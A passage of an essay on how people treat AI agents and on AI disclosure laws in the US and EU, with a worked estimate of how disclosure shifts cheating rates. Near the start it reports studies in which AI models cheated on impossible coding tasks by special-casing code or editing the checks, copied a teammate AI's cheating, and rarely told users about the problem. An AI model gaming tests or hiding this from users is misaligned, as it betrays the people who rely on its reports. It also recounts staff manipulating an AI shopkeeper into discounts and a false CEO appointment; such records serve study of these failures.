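Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models have instead examined whether a model cheats when nobody has told it to. In these tests, the model has to write code that passes a faulty check, which it can do only by cheating, for example by adding a special case to the code or editing the check.

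*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 44 model versions, given 60 attempts each, cheated in 64% of attempts overall. Individual versions ranged from never cheating to always cheating. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, cheated in 80% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5, from September, never cheated. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, from 2025, always cheated. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of attempts when a teammate AI behaved honestly and in 98% when the teammate cheated.

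These results can't show whether the same models would obey a dishonest principal, because a model could refuse to lie about a die roll and still cheat to pass a check, or the reverse. They do mean that an honest principal may get dishonest work, and that asking the model beforehand is a poor safeguard. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of the impossible coding tasks. The models that cheated clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of cases.

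The property firm also can't tell from a padded invoice whether the technician asked her AI agent to add the extra hours, gave it only a goal, or wanted an honest bill and didn't check the one it produced. Using an agent makes it easier for her to deny that she asked for the extra hours.

### Shops with an AI behind the counter

The best-documented dealings outside the laboratory between people and an AI that handles someone else's money took place in a small office shop. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the stock, set the prices and exchange text messages with customers, who were Anthropic staff.

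Customers talked the AI shopkeeper into offering discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and lost the most money selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was on the staff, the AI announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

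Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, in which weeks with a loss became rare. The company also put a second AI in charge of the first. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the AI manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Part of the improvement came from customers, who had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

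Some staff had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. The AI also announced that a member of staff was the company's new chief executive, because of an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system in their newsroom, and according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), they quickly manipulated it.

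The customers in the office shop presumably knew that their employer and its partner were responsible for the AI, but they tricked it anyway. This does not show that ordinary customers would do the same, because Anthropic regarded the tricks as useful tests, the staff were having fun, and the sums were small. There was also no human shopkeeper for comparison. A person would have refused most of these requests, and customers who expect a refusal may never ask, so the losses reflect the AI's weakness as well as the customers' conduct.

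Staff also gave the AI honest advice, sometimes against their own interest, which suggests that people who are happy to exploit an AI may still correct its mistakes. The employee who questioned the staff discount stood to lose it. When the AI was about to agree to buy and sell onions at a fixed future price, another employee warned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A third told the AI that its offer of $10 an hour for a security guard was below California's minimum wage.

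### Working for an AI manager

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of businesses with human staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, the agent running the company's San Francisco shop, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna made mistakes in its employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune reports that Andon Labs guarantees the employees' pay.

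A café in Stockholm has an AI manager called Mona. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas explained that they could not cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying its strangest purchases to customers.

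The baristas evidently paid attention to what their manager did, but 120 eggs in a kitchen with no way to boil them are easy to notice. A schedule that leaves one shift short, or an invoice slightly above the agreed price, is easier to miss. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when they knew that their AI was unreliable, and the café staff have often seen that theirs is too, so they might become less watchful under a more reliable manager.

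Stories like these can't show whether people work less carefully for an AI than they would for a person. The staff also have little chance to cheat as the technician could, because their pay is guaranteed and they don't bill the AI for hours nobody else can see. Researchers could test the question fairly by planting a fault behind the hatch and sending contractors identical briefs from the same firm, some signed by a manager and some by an AI agent. The firm would pay all the contractors on the same terms. The researchers could then count how many found the fault and compare the hours they billed with the hours they worked.

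## Disclosure laws since 2018, and their effect on care

Researchers in experiments choose who learns that a counterparty is an AI, but elsewhere the law increasingly requires disclosure. Lawmakers want to protect people who deal with AI systems, but disclosure can also change how those people treat the firm behind the system. The table gives the main rules on conversations with AI in the United States and the European Union.

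| Rule | Who must disclose, and when | Main exceptions | Workers and business dealings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2018) | Anyone who uses a bot online to deceive people into a purchase, sale or vote | No liability if they disclose the bot | Not limited to consumers | In force since July 2019 |
| Utah (2025) | Suppliers using generative AI with a consumer who clearly asks | No general duty unless asked | Consumer transactions only | In force |
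| Maine (2025) | Anyone whose chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer | Chatbots that would mislead nobody | Consumers only | In force |
| Companion chatbot laws (12 states) | Chatbot providers, at the start or repeatedly, depending on the state | Business uses, except in Hawaii | Mostly outside the laws | In force in California, Hawaii and New York; 2027 in the other nine |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people, by the first interaction | Obvious cases; some law enforcement | Included | In force since 2 August 2026 |

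### American state laws

Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* describes California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) as the first law of its kind in any American state. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies only to someone who intends to mislead a person about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. If an AI client hired the technician with an accurate brief and never mentioned that it was software, the firm would probably not be breaking this law, because nobody would have deceived her about the job. If the brief were false, the firm might be breaking it. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but in August 2025 a committee held the bill back.

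In 2025 the Maine Legislature banned the use of chatbots in trade in ways that could make a reasonable consumer think they were dealing with a human, unless the consumer is clearly notified otherwise. The rule requires no proof of intent. According to the Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers*, the aim is transparency, and the state can sue companies that break the rule. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier must disclose its use of generative AI only when a consumer clearly asks, although regulated occupations have a separate duty to disclose it prominently. Neither rule would help the technician, because she sells her work to the firm and is not its consumer.

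Most recent American laws concern companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would take it for one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat this reminder at least every three hours. The law leaves out bots that companies use only for customer service or their own operations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found exceptions for business use in every state's law but Hawaii's. They note that Washington's law goes furthest on disclosure because it will require providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

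Legislators have since added stricter rules for children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that from January 2027 developers may not design chatbots that pretend to be human to minors in New York. Lecher (2026) explains in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that a California law from September 2026 limits the time minors can spend with chatbots.

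Colorado's new AI law does concern work. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law gives people information and rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. These include decisions about employment, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. A worker might therefore learn that software helped decide whether she got a job, but that is different from learning that the client sending her instructions is software.

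### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European rule is much broader. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that people know they are interacting with an AI. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the property firm rents its agent from a software company, the software company must build in the disclosure. If the firm develops the agent itself, the firm must do so. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

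White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU's July 2026 amendments delayed some of the Act's main obligations. They did not delay the disclosure duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a short grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that other software can detect it.

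The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the rule should work in practice, although they are not binding. They cover consumers and professionals, including people who act for a company. An AI agent that negotiates, makes bookings or concludes contracts must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for. So in Europe, the technician should learn that her client is software and which firm is behind it.

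On a phone call, the system should say at the start that it is an AI. Neither a distinctive tone nor an ambiguous word such as "assistant" is enough. The chatbot that phoned Chinese truck drivers called itself "AI customer service" and then the dispatcher. That would be a doubtful case in Europe, because the Commission also warns against human-like representations that could mislead people. A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that the person is confused.

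Two exceptions matter for work. The first applies when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's example is an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. It wants providers to use this exception only when almost no doubt remains, and not when the audience may include children or other vulnerable people. A freelance technician who gets a message from an unfamiliar client would probably not count as trained staff. The second exception covers AI-written messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main contact. The duty still applies if a person could merely step in.

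### What the laws are for

None of these disclosure rules addresses whether people will be honest with the AI. The American rules aim to stop deception, inform consumers or protect users of companion chatbots, especially children. The part of the AI Act's preamble that explains Article 50 lists the risk as "impersonation or deception" (*Recital 132*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Commission adds fraud, manipulation and threats to people's autonomy and dignity.

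The Commission comes closest to addressing diligence when it writes that disclosure should help people "avoid overreliance" on AI systems and judge how far to trust them. It hopes people will check the AI's work more carefully, but the evidence that a label alone achieves this is not encouraging. Labels hardly changed how persuasive AI-written arguments were, and in the call centre the AI label led new employees to correct fewer of their mistakes.

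In one of the Commission's examples, an AI hotline where the public can report crimes must disclose that it is an AI, even if the police run it. Disclosure may help a fraud victim who is too embarrassed to tell a person what happened, but it may also make it easier to file a false report. The experiments on cheating and candour suggest both effects, though none of them involved reporting a crime.

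### When disclosure can change average honesty

A disclosure can change how careful people are only if they don't already know that they are dealing with an AI. Borrowers recognised the Chinese debt collector's synthetic voice without a warning, and nearly everyone who chatted with the persuasive bot in Britain knew that it was an AI. In such cases, a legal notice would not make people any less honest than they already are with a machine.

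When people can't tell whether they are dealing with an AI, they have to assume that anyone might be one. A person who suspects that the voice on the phone is a machine may be less honest with it, even if it belongs to a human clerk. A disclosure rule can therefore help human clerks too, by removing the doubt.

The Zurich coin-toss experiments give rates for a rough calculation. Students falsely reported 7.6% of losing tosses as wins to a live caller and 23.4% to a web form. Suppose half of a person's counterparties are human and half are AI. With disclosure, the average cheating rate is

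0.5 × 7.6% + 0.5 × 23.4% = 15.5%

Without disclosure, the cheating rate depends on how people behave when they think the other party is equally likely to be a human or an AI. If cheating rises in proportion to the chance that the other party is an AI, people cheat at 15.5% with everyone. Disclosure would not change that average, but people would cheat humans less and AIs more. The table includes two other cases. In one, people give the other party the benefit of the doubt and cheat at 10%. In the other, doubt alone raises cheating to 20%.

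| Behaviour when unsure | Cheating without disclosure, with everyone | With disclosure: humans | With disclosure: AIs | With disclosure: average | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the doubt | 10% | 7.6% | 23.4% | 15.5% | +5.5 points |
| In proportion to belief | 15.5% | 7.6% | 23.4% | 15.5% | none |
| Doubt is enough | 20% | 7.6% | 23.4% | 15.5% | −4.5 points |

Disclosure reduces cheating against humans in all three cases and increases it against AIs. Only the effect on the average is in dispute.

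These rates are only illustrations. They come from students in 2013 and 2014, and neither the web form nor the recorded voice (about 20%) was an AI. People may treat a modern voice agent differently. The calculation also assumes that the AIs and humans deal with equally honest people over equal sums.

The inequality for lying shows why people might fall into any of the three cases. Recall the student who could gain 8 francs by claiming nine wins. The lie causes her discomfort worth 3 francs, and looking like a liar costs her 7 francs with a person and 1 with a machine. If she thinks the chance of a machine is *b*, her total cost is

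3 + 7 × (1 − *b*) + 1 × *b* = 10 − 6*b*

She lies if this is less than 8, which happens when *b* is above one third. At even odds, she would lie to everyone. With disclosure, she would lie only to machines.

Suppose another student has the same feelings but could gain only 6 francs. He lies only if *b* is above two thirds, so at even odds he is honest with everyone, and disclosure would make him start lying to machines. A disclosure rule's effect on average honesty therefore depends on how many people are like each student. The rule doesn't change the behavior of people who always lie or never lie.

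Not every firm will obey. Suppose that 80% of the AIs in the example disclose what they are. Of every 100 counterparties, 50 humans and 10 AIs then stay silent, so a silent one has a one-in-six chance of being an AI. If cheating rises linearly with the believed chance of facing an AI, it is 10.2% with silent counterparties and 23.4% with AIs that disclose, and the average is again 15.5%. The humans still face more cheating than they would under full compliance, because people can't distinguish them from the undisclosed AIs, and the firms using those AIs benefit from the confusion.

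### Evidence from uncertain identity

The best test would be an experiment in which people knew that their counterparty might be a person or an AI. Dvorak and colleagues created this condition in their games. Players who could not tell whether ChatGPT had made the decision gave their partners the benefit of the doubt. If half of the partners used ChatGPT, and unsure players sent money about 74% of the time, as they did with people, disclosure would cut the average to about 68%.

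Other findings suggest the same. Jobseekers who were told nothing about who would match them with employers took part as often as those who expected a person. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with bots that passed as people than with bots they knew to be bots. But people in both cases may not have been in doubt, because they may have assumed they were dealing with a person.

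Not knowing whether they are facing a person or a program can make people cooperate more than they do with known humans. In an experiment that March described, people cooperated more when they might be facing a tit-for-tat program, since that possibility gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. If every program disclosed itself, selfish players would lose that reason when they met a human.

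None of these experiments measured lying, and doubt about whether the other party is human may affect lying differently. A player in a trust game who treats a possible human badly must accept that she may have hurt someone. But someone who wants to pad an invoice may be glad of an excuse to assume that only software will read it. Von Schenk and colleagues found this kind of self-serving belief when people did not know who would receive a machine's earnings. However, shoppers who worried about the impression they made tended to assume that an unidentified agent was human, and people like them would probably stay honest.

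People's assumptions may also change as AI callers become common. People who had rarely spoken to an AI agent had good reason to think an unidentified caller was human. If most callers are software in a few years, people may assume the opposite, and human clerks would then gain the most from disclosing that they are human.

An experiment could settle the question by having people report coin tosses to a counterparty they know is a person, one they know is an AI, or one equally likely to be either. Researchers would compare the cheating rate in the uncertain group with the average of the other two. Based on how much results varied in the Zurich recorded-voice group, they would need roughly 550 people in each group to detect a difference of 5.5 points reliably, whereas the Zurich groups had fewer than 90.

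### Reasons to require disclosure anyway

Even if disclosure made people slightly less honest on average, there would be good reasons to require it, the simplest being consent. Some people don't want to discuss a loan or a job with a machine, and they can't refuse if they don't know that they're talking to one. The 79.7% drop in loan sales after early disclosure suggests that the information mattered to customers.

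People may refuse to deal with a disclosed AI for poor reasons, as critics of disclosure laws can point out. The undisclosed chatbot sold loans as well as proficient workers did, and applicants interviewed by an AI in the Philippines got more job offers than those interviewed by recruiters. An applicant who hangs up on principle may lose a job she wanted. That loss matters, but it is a weak argument for deceiving her, because a company that believes its AI serves people better can say so when it discloses the AI.

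Disclosure also protects people from deception, a benefit that does not depend on how well the AI performs. Software can imitate hesitation, sympathy or a friendly manner in thousands of calls at once, and the listener may respond to feelings that nobody has. A disclosure rule can also help an authority act against fraudsters, who will ignore it, particularly where, as in Maine, the authority need not prove an intent to deceive.

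Another reason for disclosure is fairness to human callers. In the proportional case, a clerk faces a cheating rate of 7.6% if no firm uses AI and 15.5% if half of all counterparties are undisclosed AIs. Firms that save on wages by using AI therefore pass part of the cost of dishonesty to firms that employ people. Disclosure returns that cost to the firms that chose AI, and some of them might then go back to human staff. If the share of AIs fell from 50% to 40%, the average cheating rate would fall from 15.5% to 13.9%.

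The main objections concern how well disclosure works. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing notices they see everywhere. A label does not reveal what the AI is trying to achieve, and in the British chatbot experiment, only showing people the bot's instructions made them noticeably harder to persuade. A dishonest person can also take a label to mean that no human is listening. Lawmakers can address this last objection and still require disclosure by considering what else people learn along with the label.

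### Adding a name, a reader or a check

Citing the need for accountability, the Commission already expects AI agents to name the person they act for. People then know whom to complain to or sue. A name could also make people more careful by reminding them that somebody bears the loss, but the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues and the one on group bargaining had conflicting results, and neither tested a company's name.

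Human review could restore the audience that kept many students honest in Zurich. The property firm might tell the technician that Maria in accounts reads every invoice, but only if that is true, since a false claim would replace one deception with another. Reviewing everything also takes up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save, and a tired reviewer may approve invoices without reading them. For published text, the Commission accepts only a deliberate examination of the substance, not a spelling check. Lawmakers could apply a similar standard to any firm that promises human review of messages or invoices.

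Under the European guidelines, a firm need not label a message as AI if a manager properly reviews and sends it. The technician would then still have a human contact who knows what she was asked to do and can judge her answer. The danger is that firms will put a manager's name on messages nobody has read.

Audits discourage lying because people fear being caught, so they can help even with people who don't care what anyone thinks of them. Hiding the audit rules made lies larger in the Paderborn experiment, so a firm could explain its checks in the same message that tells people they are dealing with an AI. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California's new law on children and chatbots requires independent audits, but those audits examine the developer, not what people tell its chatbot.

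There is less reason for a law to require a firm to explain its own checks. The firm loses money when invoices are padded, so it already has a motive to explain its checks, and a detailed public account could show cheats which claims nobody verifies. There is more reason to require disclosure of the principal's name, because a firm may prefer to stay anonymous when its agent makes a bad offer or asks for something improper, and the person on the other side can't find out the name without the firm's help.
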